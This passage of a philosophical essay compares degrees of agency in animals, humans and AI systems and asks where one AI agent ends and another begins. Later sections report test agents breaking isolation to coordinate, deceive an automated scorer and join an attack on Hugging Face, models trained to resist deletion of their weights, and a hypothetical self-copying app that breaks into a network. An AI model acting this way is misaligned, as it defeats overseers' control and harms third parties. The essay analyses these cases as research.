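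The range of situations matters more than the number of successes. If the engineer records the planner's choices only while sugar is worth 10, the table will match the planner perfectly until the sugar is spoiled. The causal test of Kenton and colleagues exposes such incomplete tables because the experimenter changes what actions lead to, but it cannot expose a table that already contains the right response to every change. Language models are especially hard to test because their training text may contain something close to whatever case the experimenter invents. If the traveller's airline goes bankrupt and the booking software immediately stops preferring fares that come with the airline's vouchers, the software may have weighed what the vouchers are now worth, or it may be following a familiar pattern from stories about bankrupt firms.

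An experimenter who can look inside a system has a better test, which is to change the value it represents for an outcome and see whether many of its choices change appropriately. Suppose a planner can obtain sugar in a thousand different situations and uses one stored value for sugar in all of them. Changing that value from 10 to 0 makes the planner choose something else wherever an alternative is worth more. A lookup table has no such value, so someone would have to rewrite its entries one at a time. In a trained network, the value of an outcome may be spread over many units, as the map of the grid seems to be, but the same test applies.

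Dennett's intentional stance works as well on a complete table as on the planner, just as it did on the two chess programs that always make the same moves. But goal-directed control depends on how a system arrives at its choices, and the table doesn't use the value of sugar or the effects of a lever to arrive at its own. These explain the table's entries only through the planner that the engineer copied, just as the meaning of the bending strip explains the thermostat's wiring only through the person who installed it.

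## Degrees of agency: comparing animals, humans and machines

The planner and the table that copies it press the same levers and differ only in how they choose them. Under a yes-or-no definition of agency, this difference either decides whether a system is an agent or doesn't count at all. A profile can record the difference by giving the two systems the same score for what they achieve and different scores for how they control it.

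Dung prefers a profile because the concept of agency has several uses, from comparing species to judging which beings matter morally, and he thinks no single account serves them all. He also considers yes-or-no accounts uninformative. If only humans are agents, or if nearly all animals and AI systems are, calling something an agent does not distinguish a bee from a cat or a chess program. Chai and Railton place nerve cells and motion-sensitive light switches at the bottom, since these only start one of a fixed set of responses to a stimulus. Above that level, they find no single scale on which to rank agents. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that without gradations, regulators may impose the same rules on a program that follows a fixed procedure and on one that decides for itself what to do next.

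### Dung's five dimensions

| Dimension | Low level | High level |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeks out or maintains certain states in many kinds of situation | Uses goal-directed control |
| Autonomy | Starts its own activity without anyone activating it | Also relies more on learning than on built-in knowledge, and can develop new goals |
| Efficacy | Controls a physical or virtual environment while a human supervises, corrects or helps | Acts successfully on the physical world without human help or monitoring |
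| Planning | Has learned that some outcomes are useful as means to others | Makes coherent plans over long periods |
| Intentionality | Has beliefs | Can also reflect on its reasons and endorse or reject them |

Dung describes only the upper level of intentionality. The lower entry follows from his view that beliefs are necessary for intentionality but are not enough to give a system reasons of its own. He leaves open whether a system could come to own its reasons in a way that requires less reflection.

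Planning counts only if the system has learned which means lead to which ends. A spider's web will catch food later, but the spider gets no score for planning because it builds the web without learning to. Dung cites the scrub jay as an animal that does plan. Caroline Raby and colleagues reported in 2007 that after scrub jays learned they would get no breakfast in one of two rooms, they stored more food there the evening before.

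A system needs some goal-directedness to score on any other dimension, because without goals it has nothing to plan for and no purpose to act on independently. The other four dimensions are conceptually independent of one another. Every living thing has at least the minimal form of the first three, so these three do little to distinguish animals, but a machine can lack any of them.

### Inner organisation and outward circumstances

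The three frameworks overlap, but some of their dimensions describe how a system works internally, while others depend on where people put it and what they let it do.

| What is measured | Dung | Chai and Railton | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuing goals | goal-directedness | goal-directedness | goal complexity | inner organisation |
| Representing the world and the available actions | part of intentionality | representation | – | inner organisation |
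| Comparing actions and choosing one | high goal-directedness | expectation; decision-making | – | inner organisation |
| Ordering steps over time | planning | planning and self-monitoring | part of goal complexity | inner organisation |
| Revising expectations after feedback | part of autonomy | learning | – | inner organisation |
| Reflecting on reasons | intentionality | – | – | inner organisation |
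| Handling many kinds of task | – | – | generality | mostly inner organisation |
| Working without direction | autonomy | autonomy | autonomy | both |
| Changing the surroundings | efficacy | – | efficacy | mostly circumstances |

Chai and Railton mention self-reflection too, but as an addition found in more sophisticated agents. Wissuchek and Zschech distinguish "cognitive" from "environmental" agency, a division much like the one in the last column.

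Autonomy has both an internal and an external side. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate it from 0 to 5, on a scale adapted from one for self-driving cars. If the booking software must ask the traveller before it pays, it is at level 3, because it depends on her for a critical decision. If she ticks a box that lets it pay for any fare under 200 euros, it rises to level 4, although nothing in the model has changed. Schreiber (2024), in *Reconsidering Agency in the Age of AI*, separates the two sides using a distinction from the cognitive scientist Tom Ziemke. Operational autonomy, the only kind that ticking the box affects, is the ability to perform set tasks without outside control. Behavioural autonomy is the ability to govern one's behaviour by one's own motivation or self-imposed goals.

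For efficacy, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel combine the size of a system's impact with the kind of environment it works in. Their grid amounts to a sum,

E = i + e,

where *i* is 1, 2 or 3 for constrained, intermediate or comprehensive impact, and *e* is 0 for a simulated environment, 1 for one that the system affects only through people, and 2 for the physical world. A system that can only observe scores 0 everywhere. A robot with a few simple movements therefore scores 3, the same as a program with complete control of a simulated city. They offer the grid as initial guidance and say the weights may need adjusting.

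### Six cases on one scale

The next table applies Dung's criteria to six of the test cases. The scores for the language-model agent are for systems of 2026.

| Case | Goal-directedness | Autonomy | Efficacy | Planning | Intentionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | low: seeks sugar but does not weigh outcomes | low: moves by itself but learns little | high: reaches food unaided | none: its useful steps are innate | none: has no beliefs to combine |
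| Rat | high: works less for spoiled food | high: learns and gains new preferences | high: finds food unaided | low: learns that a lever is a means to food | low at most: may have beliefs, reflection unproven |
| Robot vacuum cleaner | low: removes dust in many different rooms | low: leaves its dock alone but cannot gain new goals | low: cleans alone, but people empty and free it | none: its maker built in the trip to the dock | none: its map serves only cleaning |
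| Language model, single prompt | low: its text consistently serves the request | none: waits for a prompt | none: someone else must act on the text | low: has learned useful intermediate steps but works within one reply | unsettled: has belief-like states, reflection unproven |
| Language-model agent | low: works around obstacles, weighing of outcomes unproven | low: continues alone once it has a task | low: makes purchases itself, usually under supervision | high: completes long software tasks | unsettled: same evidence as for the model |
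| Adult human | high: drops a plan when its result loses value | high: learns and sets her own goals | high: acts without help | high: saves for retirement | high: can question and reject her reasons |

Some of these scores follow Dung's own remarks about living things, mammals and language models, and the rest come from applying his criteria. His efficacy scale measures how little something depends on human help, not how large its effects are, so a bacterium scores high and a program that can spend thousands of euros scores low.

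### Chatbots in 2024 and agents in 2026

In 2024, Dung observed that ChatGPT starts acting only when prompted, and that language models without additions produce only text. He concluded that they lack even minimal autonomy and efficacy. He added that a chatbot's ability to plan is severely constrained if it cannot retain knowledge between conversations. These conclusions still hold for a 2026 model used in the same way, because they depend more on how people use the model than on how capable it is.

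In their July 2026 update, Chai and Railton describe digital agents such as Claude Code, OpenClaw and Cursor Agent, which work through websites, command lines and other software. They report that companies are deploying such agents in software engineering and research, whereas robots remain largely in research and early deployment. People still specify most of the digital agents' end goals.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest estimating the complexity of a system's goals by how long its tasks take a person. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reports 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) reports at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and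 METR warns that its test tasks cannot reliably measure anything longer.

This is good but limited evidence for a higher planning score. The 16 hours are how long the tasks take a person, not how long the model ran unattended. The model also fails half of the tasks of that length, and the tasks are mostly in software. Chai and Railton still consider it an open question how far larger models alone will lead to reliable long-term planning.

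The evidence for autonomy is weaker. Dung's minimal level requires only that a system start its own activity, and a chatbot seems to meet it if a timer sends it the prompt "check the fares" every hour. If whoever set the timer counts as starting the activity, then a vacuum cleaner that runs on a schedule has no autonomy either. The higher level requires learning and new goals. The parameters of most models stay fixed during use, although an agent can keep notes between tasks, and Chai and Railton mention methods that let a model adapt while it works.

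Intentionality has changed least. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that language agents have a structure familiar from everyday psychology. Its main example is Smallville, a simulated village built by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, whose inhabitants choose what to do by "observing", "reflecting" and "planning". In Smallville, reflecting means that the program prompts the model to draw general conclusions from a villager's stored observations, such as that a neighbour loves music. Reflection in Dung's sense would require the villager to consider whether this is a good reason to invite the neighbour to a concert, and to drop the plan if it is not.

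### Whether efficacy belongs to the individual

If the traveller withdraws the software's permission to pay, the software's efficacy falls even though the model's parameters stay the same. This is awkward for the view that agency is an internal property of an individual.

Dung accepts a similar result for people. Patients with locked-in syndrome are conscious but can move only their eyes. He says they lack efficacy and therefore have diminished agency, though they are still agents and score high on the other four dimensions. People with paralysed legs do not have diminished agency, because they have many other ways to affect their surroundings.

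The French journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby developed locked-in syndrome after a stroke in 1995. He dictated a book by blinking his left eyelid while an assistant recited the alphabet. On Dung's definition, the book would not count towards his efficacy because it reached the world only through her mediation, even though Bauby was its author. A healthy manager who dictates letters also relies on someone else. Mediation seems to reduce a person's share in the result only when the mediator makes some of the decisions.

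It helps to separate an ability from the opportunity to use it. A pianist on a desert island still has the ability to play, even without a piano. Similarly, the booking software's skill in using whatever tools are available is a property of the software, but its permission to use the payment form is part of its circumstances. One could measure the skill by giving two systems the same tools and comparing the results. On this view, Bauby lost opportunities to act but was no less an agent.

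Kasirzadeh and Gabriel draw the opposite conclusion from the same facts. They note that a single underlying model can have very different profiles depending on its environment and tools, and they recommend reassessing systems regularly for each use. Their approach suits a regulator, who needs to know what a program can do with access to a bank account. But a profile that changes with the program's permissions describes the program and its permissions together, so it cannot show how much agency the program has from its own organisation.

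### Rankings and thresholds

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give profiles for four systems, all older than the leading ones of 2026:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Under Dung's rule, one system can rank above another only if it scores no lower on any dimension. This settles three of the six comparisons. Claude ranks above AlphaGo and ChatGPT, and the car ranks above AlphaGo. The car and Claude have no overall ranking, because the car is more autonomous and Claude is more general. Adding the scores would put the car ahead by 14 to 13, but counting generality twice would tie them at 16, and the concept of agency does not determine how much generality should count. A rat and a language-model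 agent also have no overall ranking, because the agent plans further ahead and the rat is more autonomous. Some critics deny that agency is a quantity at all.

The individual scores also depend on judgement. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define level 3 of goal complexity as the ability to break a complex goal into sub-goals. They give ChatGPT-3.5 that score, but also say it lacks the kind of reasoning that divides sufficiently complex requests into subtasks. Wissuchek and Zschech tested and refined their framework by having OpenAI's Deep Research tool apply it to 43 systems. They had the tool repeat the process and review its earlier results, which tests consistency better than accuracy.

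The choice of dimensions is also unsettled. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes preference rigidity, independent operation and goal persistence, to measure agency separately from intelligence. Dung expects high scores for planning to go with general intelligence, so on his account a more intelligent system will often have more agency. If persistence matters instead, a less intelligent program that keeps pursuing its goal could score higher than a more intelligent one that is easily diverted.

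A profile still needs a threshold for agency, because even a stone could have a profile, with zero in every column. Dung sets the threshold at minimal goal-directedness. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also require an agent to have a goal, but they add that it must be able to influence its environment. On Dung's account, a chess program not connected to a board could still be an agent. Chai and Railton are less strict about the lower boundary. They see little reason to deny that a robot vacuum cleaner or a sponge larva has some claim to agency. The larva has no real nervous system, but it swims towards light, avoids immediate threats and finds a place to settle on a reef.

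Whether a thermostat is an agent depends on where the definition of goal-directedness sets the threshold. A thermostat maintains a temperature despite open windows and cold nights, which seems to meet Dung's wording. But it does so in only one kind of situation, and ascribing a goal to it adds little to a description of its switch. A profile can describe how agents differ, but it doesn't settle whether the thermostat is one.

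### Copied behaviour and unfamiliar behaviour

Rats that have received electric shocks they could not escape often fail to escape later shocks, even when they can. Psychologists call this learned helplessness and have used it as a model of human depression. A language-model agent that stops trying after repeated failures may look similar, but it has learned from text that contains many examples of people giving up, and it may be imitating them. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) points out that this explanation does not apply to the rat, which has not learned from text. The paper adds that no one has yet specified what evidence would show that a machine's state corresponds to a human process rather than to text about one.

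A model that writes "I will keep trying until it works" may have copied the sentence from a novel, but it cannot copy a working program for a specification that someone wrote this morning. Results on new tasks are therefore better evidence of agency than anything a system writes about itself. They support scores for planning and efficacy but reveal little about intentionality, because a system could complete the task without considering whether its reasons were good.

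The way a system was trained can also show that it did not copy a behaviour from humans. AlphaZero was trained without human games, so its chess sacrifices cannot be imitations of human players. For a language model, researchers could remove all descriptions of a behaviour from the training text and see whether the behaviour still appears. Susan Schneider and Edwin Turner proposed a similar test for machine consciousness. Such tests are hard to carry out with a large model, because the filter would have to catch every allusion to the behaviour, including those in novels and jokes, and the model might still reconstruct the idea from the remaining text.

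Changing a system's internal states, such as the value it assigns to an outcome, avoids the problem more directly because it tests what produces the behaviour. It may also show that a system can have agency even if it learned by copying. Children learn to plan partly by imitating adults, and they really do plan. Similarly, a model trained to continue text written by people who pursue goals might learn a working method for pursuing goals. The internal test can distinguish such a method from copied wording, but only if researchers know which states to change.

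Agency can also go unnoticed because it looks unfamiliar. Dodder, a parasitic plant, must find a host soon after it sprouts. Justin Runyon and colleagues showed in 2006 that its seedlings grow towards the smell of a tomato plant and prefer it to the smell of wheat. This is easy to miss without time-lapse photography. A machine's behaviour might be equally hard to recognise. A program that recommends videos could gradually shift viewers' tastes towards whatever is easiest to predict, although no single recommendation would look unusual.

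Statistical measures of goal-directedness, such as the one by MacDermott and colleagues, help with these comparisons because they don't require behaviour to resemble a human's. But they detect only goals about outcomes that someone has thought to measure. Dung thinks autonomy and efficacy are usually visible in behaviour, though he makes an exception for future systems that might deceive their observers.

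### When a stricter standard for machines is fair

Researchers also hold animals to a strict standard. In 1894 the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan advised colleagues not to explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental faculty if a lower one could explain it. In 2007 Allison Foote and Jonathon Crystal reported on rats that could decline a test of how long a sound had lasted. The rats declined more often when the answer was hard to judge, so they seemed to know they were unsure. Critics replied that simple learning about rewards could produce the same pattern.

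However, animals are often credited with the lower levels of agency without being tested. Dung expects minimal planning in all mammals, although researchers have tested only some species. This is reasonable because mammals share ancestors and much of their brain structure, so a result in rats is evidence about mice. It is weaker evidence about a machine that behaves like a rat but works differently. Results on one language model, though, provide some evidence about others with a similar design and training.

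Other differences in treatment are harder to defend. Researchers had concluded that language models handled deeply nested sentences worse than people did, but Andrew Lampinen pointed out in 2022 that the people had received instructions and training and the models had not. Large models did better than the people when given a short prompt containing examples. Rats also get many practice sessions before researchers test whether they understand what a lever does.

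Critics also cite a model's inconsistent answers as evidence that it has no stable beliefs or preferences, but human answers can also change with the wording of a question. In a 1981 experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, 72% of participants chose the safer of two medical programmes when the description mentioned lives saved, but only 22% did when it mentioned deaths, although the outcomes were the same. The philosopher Cameron Buckner uses the term "anthropofabulation" for measuring animals or machines against an exaggerated picture of human performance.

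A machine should not face a stricter standard just because it was designed or is made of silicon. Dung argues that agents could have different origins and be made of different materials, and that it would be implausible to deny agency to a machine that behaved and functioned exactly as a human does. Training on human text is a better reason for a stricter standard, because it could explain the machine's behaviour without agency. It justifies asking for more evidence when a model generates text about having reconsidered its reasons, but not when the question is whether the software bought a ticket. Researchers can also run the same model a thousand times and alter its internal states between runs. When they have that access, it is fair to ask for such evidence, even though nobody could collect it from a rat.

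## Where one agent ends and another begins

A researcher who runs the same model a thousand times may be testing one agent a thousand times or a thousand agents once each. Every point notion of agency has to specify which, because it attributes agency to an individual.

It is usually easy to tell where a rat begins and ends as an agent. One body holds the eyes that see the lever, the brain that has learned what the lever does, the muscles that press it and the stomach that needs the food. When an experimenter moves the rat to another cage, all of these go with it. People who consider the rat an agent for different reasons therefore still agree that the agent is the whole animal.

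The corresponding parts of a language-model system can be separate. The software that books the flight to Lisbon uses a set of weights (the model's parameters) that thousands of other programs may be using at the same time. It keeps a record of one conversation, presents a character with a name and a manner, and stores notes that remain after the conversation ends. It may also start copies of itself to search several airlines at once.

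| Candidate | Earlier definitions it could meet | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| The trained weights | Dretske's test, because they hold what training has taught | Stored numbers do not sense or choose anything until a computer runs them |
| One running conversation | Acting on beliefs and desires; goal-directed control | It usually affects nothing beyond its own text |
| The character the model presents | Belief and desire as Dennett understands them; Korsgaard's practical identity | It can change in the middle of a conversation |
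| The model with its memory and tools | Franklin and Graesser's definition; Dung's higher level of planning | Its owner can replace any part, including the model |
| A group of copies working together | List and Pettit's three conditions | The copies may pursue conflicting goals |

The definition based on self-maintenance fits none of the five well, because people draw their boundaries, while an organism draws its own. A model with memory and tools would come closest if it also paid for its own servers.

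The number of agents also depends on which candidate is counted. If a company serves one model to a million people at once, there is one set of weights but a million conversations. Jones, Ladyman and Nefdt (2026), in *Counting (on) large language models*, propose four levels of analysis for counting such systems, partly by analogy with software. Someone who asks how many word processors an office has could likewise mean products, versions or installed copies, and each question has a definite answer. But knowing how many sets of weights and conversations there are doesn't settle which of them acts.

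### Whether the choice of boundary is arbitrary

For Abel and colleagues, the difficulty is not special to language models. Each of the four commitments in their reference frames goes with a property that they take agency to need, mostly following Barandiaran and his co-authors:

- Individuality requires a boundary. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person with a stick, which may or may not count as part of the person, depending on the activity. Similarly, one can draw the boundary of a learning program around its whole neural network or around only the last few layers, and this can change which policy is best for it.
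- Being the source of an action requires a choice of causal variables. The method of Kenton and colleagues can find an agent with one set of variables and none with another.
- Having a goal requires a principle that separates meaningful goals from trivial ones. One could say that a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees has the goal of setting 20 degrees, or that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. In reinforcement learning, a reward of zero for every outcome is consistent with any behaviour at all, so behaviour alone never fixes the goal.
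- Adaptivity requires a decision about which changes count, since a working thermostat changes its output but not its rule.

Agency requires all four properties, so it depends on the frame as well, and Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary.

A measurement can require a frame and still give the same result in every frame. For example, observers moving at different steady speeds all measure the same speed of light in a vacuum. Abel and colleagues claim that different frames give opposite verdicts about the source of action in some cases, and about adaptivity in many. They make a stronger claim about goals, that for nearly all systems, whether a goal is meaningful depends on an arbitrary reference point. But the examples of the rock and the broken thermostat show only that some principle must exclude trivial goals, not that plausible principles would give different results for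 a rat looking for food. The rat might still be an agent in every plausible frame, even if the thermostat is not.

An observer has to choose where to draw the boundary, but the choice need not be arbitrary. Suppose she draws it around the front half of the rat and the lever. To predict what this object will do, she must keep checking the rat's back legs, and its parts separate when the rat walks away. If she draws the boundary at the rat's skin, she can predict a good deal from what the rat senses, what it has learned and how hungry it is, and the same boundary works in another cage. Abel and colleagues mention predictive or explanatory power as a possible principle for choosing frames, but leave it to further research. If this principle is sound, a frame is still necessary, but some frames are worse than others regardless of taste.

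They could answer that the best boundary depends on what one wants to predict. This is a better objection than the complaint that preferring good predictions is itself a commitment, since every science makes that commitment. For a rat, the skin is the best boundary for nearly all questions. For the booking software, the record of the conversation matters most for predicting its next sentence, the weights for predicting how it will greet a stranger tomorrow, and the tools for predicting whether it can pay for the ticket. This gives several well-founded boundaries, but a point notion needs a single individual. Floridi and Sanders's levels of abstraction have the same problem.

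### What a user is talking to

Philosophers have recently approached the problem by asking what replies when someone messages a chatbot. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that it is a "quasi-agent" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. He identifies it with a virtual entity tied to a conversation's memory, not with the abstract model or the hardware.

*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) sets out Chalmers's reasons. A model is an abstract function that does not change during a conversation, and it behaves too differently across conversations to have one coherent set of beliefs. Hardware is also a poor candidate, because a provider may process one message in New York and the next in Texas, while a single chip handles many conversations at once. This leaves the "virtual instance", the model as it runs on one conversation, wherever the computing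 takes place. But providers sometimes switch models mid-conversation, for instance to one that reasons for longer, so Chalmers prefers the "thread", a series of virtual instances in which each takes over the conversation from the one before.

Jonathan Birch thinks the lasting conversational partner is an illusion, because nothing in the machine persists long enough to be one. In his view, only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect the computation of one token to that of the next.

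Beckmann and Butlin reply by describing how a model uses earlier text. For every token, it computes "keys", which indicate what kind of information is there, and "values", which carry the information, and the software stores both. At a later token, the model computes a "query" and compares it with the stored keys. It then takes in the sum

w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ,

where v₁ to vₙ are the stored values and each weight w is larger the better the corresponding key matches the query. In Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, the prediction made at token 101 draws on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 links of this kind to earlier tokens.

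Some of these links carry something like an intention. Researchers at Anthropic asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A representation of "rabbit" was active before Claude wrote the first word of the line, and it influenced the words leading up to "rabbit". If a different model took over after "His hunger", it could not use the stored keys and values, which work only in the model that computed them. It would have to process the transcript afresh and might plan to end on "habit". Beckmann and Butlin conclude that a different model means a different mind, so they prefer the virtual instance to Chalmers's thread.

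This shows that more than a transcript carries over from one token to the next, but Birch can reply that the keys and values can be fully recovered from the transcript and the weights, the two things he mentions. The software usually recomputes them this way when a conversation moves to another server. Whether they make a lasting individual depends on whether the earlier state itself must go on to produce the later words, or whether it is enough that the information survives.

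### The character and the word "I"

*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* gives a different answer.

The paper (2026) argues that the character has a mind if its behaviour shows real psychological patterns, which let people predict that behaviour accurately and without too much effort. On this view, the underlying model only simulates the character and has no mind. A conversation can therefore pass from one model to another without losing the character, as long as those patterns continue.

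Beckmann and Butlin agree that characters matter, but they look for them inside the model. Christina Lu and colleagues had three models play 275 roles and recorded their internal activity. In one model, Gemma, four dimensions accounted for 70% of the variation between roles, and the main one measured how close the model was to its usual role as a helpful assistant. During a long conversation about its own experience, another model, Qwen, drifted away from the assistant role and began to claim that it was conscious. When the researchers kept its activity near the assistant end of that dimension, it stopped making those claims.

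Beckmann and Butlin then edited the stored keys and values from Qwen's own earlier turns in such a conversation, shifting them towards the assistant by about 15%. They asked "who are you?" ten times. The unedited model always called itself a "ghost in the machine", while the edited model always called itself a "language model". They describe the experiment as preliminary, but it suggests that a character persists partly through the keys and values stored from its earlier turns.

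Beckmann and Butlin consider two further candidates for the mind. It might last only as long as one character is active in one conversation, or it might be present wherever a given model adopts that character. The case of the railway worker Phineas Gage is a difficulty for the view that a new character means a new mind. His personality changed radically after an iron rod went through his brain, yet he kept his memories, and people usually regard him as the same man. Likewise, a new character in a conversation has access to everything that came before. A difficulty for the view that one mind spans many conversations is that nothing learned in one is available in another. Beckmann and Butlin leave both views open, along with the view that the mind is the virtual instance.

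This lack of connection seems to rule out the wider unit as an agent, at least on the belief-desire theory. A belief that the Friday flight is full, formed in one conversation, cannot combine with another traveller's wish to leave on Friday unless something such as a shared memory connects the two.

Shanahan (2025), in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, thinks a model's "I" can legitimately refer to the underlying model in one context and to a single conversation in another, so we don't have to choose between them. This seems right about how the word is used. "I was trained on books" fits the model, and "I suggested that a minute ago" fits the conversation. But his account helps less with deciding which of them performed an action, such as buying a ticket.

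Asking a model where it begins and ends will not help much either, because training can change its answer. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, trained five models to identify "I" with their weights, their running process, their model family, their goal or their preferences. Each version learned from 1,200 short dialogues that expressed no wishes or value judgements. Before this training, fewer than 1% of answers described an identical copy running elsewhere as "me". Afterwards, the figure was 70% for models that identified with their weights, 80% for goals, 83% for preferences and 0% for the running process.

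The training also changed their choices in written scenarios. Models that identified with their weights rejected a proposal to delete every copy of those weights 45 percentage points more often than before. Yet they approved their own shutdown in 74% of cases if an identical copy would take over, compared with 47% for the untrained models. A model's account of its own boundary is therefore poor evidence of where the boundary was before anyone trained it to give that account, but the account can affect what the model tries to preserve. Dung and Christopher Register propose that the boundary should reflect a system's concern for its own welfare, if it has any. If they are right, a developer might be able to move the boundary with a small set of examples.

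### Colonies and companies

Biologists and philosophers asked whether a group can be one agent long before there were language models. When a colony of *Temnothorax* ants needs a new nest, scouts inspect possible sites and recruit others to the good ones. Once enough ants have gathered at a site, they start carrying the rest of the colony there. Takao Sasaki and Stephen Pratt reported in 2011 that adding a third, inferior nest changed how single ants chose between two others but did not change the choices of whole colonies, so the colony's preferences were more consistent than its members'. It is therefore easier to predict where the ants will live by treating the colony as the one that chooses.

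Companies show how a group's view can differ from its members' views. Suppose three directors agree to launch a product only if it is both safe and profitable:

| Director | Is it safe? | Is it profitable? | Should we launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | yes | no | no |
| Clara | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each director is consistent, but a company that followed the majority on every question would not be. The company can avoid this by having the directors vote only on safety and profit and basing the launch decision on the results. It then launches the product even though two of its three directors oppose the launch. List and Pettit use cases like this to argue that a group agent's attitudes are not simply the majority's attitudes. A crowd leaving a stadium has no such procedure, and it can function as a crowd even if its members' opinions are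 inconsistent with one another.

AI designers have built groups of this kind on purpose. In *Anchoring Distributed Agency*, Boer and Sileno describe a long tradition of organising specialised components to look like one intelligent agent from outside. IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, had many question-answering components that competed to produce the best-scoring answer. They had no other purpose, so there is little reason to count them as separate agents.

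### About 700 agents in one attack

A case from July 2026 is much harder to classify. OpenAI was testing AI agents on cybersecurity tasks and meant them to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts more than 70,000 messages and files, and reports that about 700 of the agents took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. METR counts each run of a model on a task as an agent, but counting each set of weights as one agent would give only a few, so "run" is the more neutral word.

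Several findings suggest a single larger agent. Many runs had received impossible tasks, and they worked together on ways to deceive the automated scorer. One run assigned hundreds of jobs to other runs, which often passed parts of them on. Together they reached results that METR thinks a single run of similar ability, even a very long one, probably could not have reached. Some runs risked failing their own tasks to gather information for what they called the "collective". Of 533 runs already active on the message board, over 90% quickly joined the attack.

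Other findings suggest that there were many agents. The runs gave themselves names, and one chose its name to distinguish itself from an earlier run with the same task. They asked one another for information, set up rules for vetoing and reserving work, and sometimes came into conflict. Even the sacrifices look less selfless on closer inspection. Runs that acted as recruiters looked for others with little budget left, and one recruiter argued that its target had no score to lose, which would matter only if the target cared about its own score.

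The high rate of joining is weak evidence that the runs form one agent. Copies of one model that face similar tasks and read the same messages will tend to do the same thing even if they are separate agents. Division of labour is better evidence, because it requires the runs to do different things for a common result.

Experiments in a harmless simulation would help decide the matter. Researchers could give a run a solvable task and plenty of budget, then see whether it still sacrificed its score for the group. They could also remove one coordinator and see whether the others redistributed its work. The actual events don't settle this. The attack's coordinators all stopped around 12 July and activity fell sharply, but many other runs stopped at the same time and the attack had produced little of use.

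The third experiment would make the group's goal worthless to it, as Adams and Dickinson did with the rat's food. The runs believed that the scorer would check how they had reached their answers, but METR understands that OpenAI had not implemented this check. Researchers could tell one run in the simulation that there was no check. If the news spread and the whole group dropped its plans, including runs that had taken on jobs without knowing their purpose, the group would be choosing its actions by their value to the group.

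The evidence so far fits many agents in a loose organisation better than one agent with many parts. This conclusion is tentative, because METR warns that it had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. The organisation itself might also have been an agent for a few days, with shared records as its beliefs and a common aim as its desire. A group and its members can be agents at the same time, as a company and its employees can.

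### Counting agents for the law

Courts may have to decide where one AI agent ends and another begins before philosophers agree on an answer. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical householder who lets an AI app improve her internet connection. The app starts seventeen copies of itself and consults several other AI systems, and some of them break into a defence contractor's network. The paper distinguishes "thin" identification, which would connect each action to a responsible human, from "thick" identification, which would separate the AI systems themselves into lasting units with coherent goals.

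Arbel and colleagues want thick identification because a penalty deters an AI system only if it impedes that system's goals. Deleting one copy achieves little if seventeen others pursue the same goal. They propose an "algorithmic corporation", which humans would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property and be sued, and it would need a secure digital certificate for every legal act. They expect the AI systems in charge to share control only with others that have the same goals, since any others might waste the corporation's money and computing power. Badly organised corporations would go bankrupt, and over time the survivors would be coherent units that respond to penalties.

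No one has tested this prediction about incentives. It also requires AI managers to recognise which other systems share their goals. This is much the same problem that the law could not solve, though the managers might have better information. If the scheme worked, the corporation would be an agent because its parts had come to work together towards a goal, not because it was registered. A point notion can accept that.

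### A person with a machine

The boundary of a human being can be uncertain too. In "The Extended Mind" (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in the notebook, as other people would recall it from memory. Clark and Chalmers argued that Otto believed the museum was at that address even before he looked it up. If they are right, and if agency consists in acting on beliefs and desires, then the notebook is part of what makes Otto an agent.

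Swarup (2025), in *Agency in the Age of AI*, warns that if someone does part of her thinking with a computer, an adversary can interfere with her plans by corrupting the computer. This danger alone does not make the computer part of her, just as a reservoir is not part of the people who drink from it, even though poisoning it harms them. Swarup also points out that agents can be overlapping groups and organisations, which the usual belief-desire-intention models cannot yet handle in general.

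Otto's notebook is a good candidate for a part of him because he always carries it, trusts what it contains and makes all the decisions himself. The traveller's booking software would resemble the notebook if it only stored her passport number and preferred seat. But it also makes decisions, comparing fares, rejecting a short connection and paying without asking her. That makes it more like an employee, and the two of them more like a small company than a single agent.

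## The objection that agency lies between actors

If the traveller and her booking software resemble a small company, why should agency belong to either of them? The booking also depends on the airline, which accepts the payment, and on the gate staff, who treat a code on her phone as a ticket. Perhaps agency lies in these dealings and not inside anyone. Critics of point notions make at least three separate claims here, though they often write as if these were a single view. An argument for one may not support the others.

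### Effect, uptake and status

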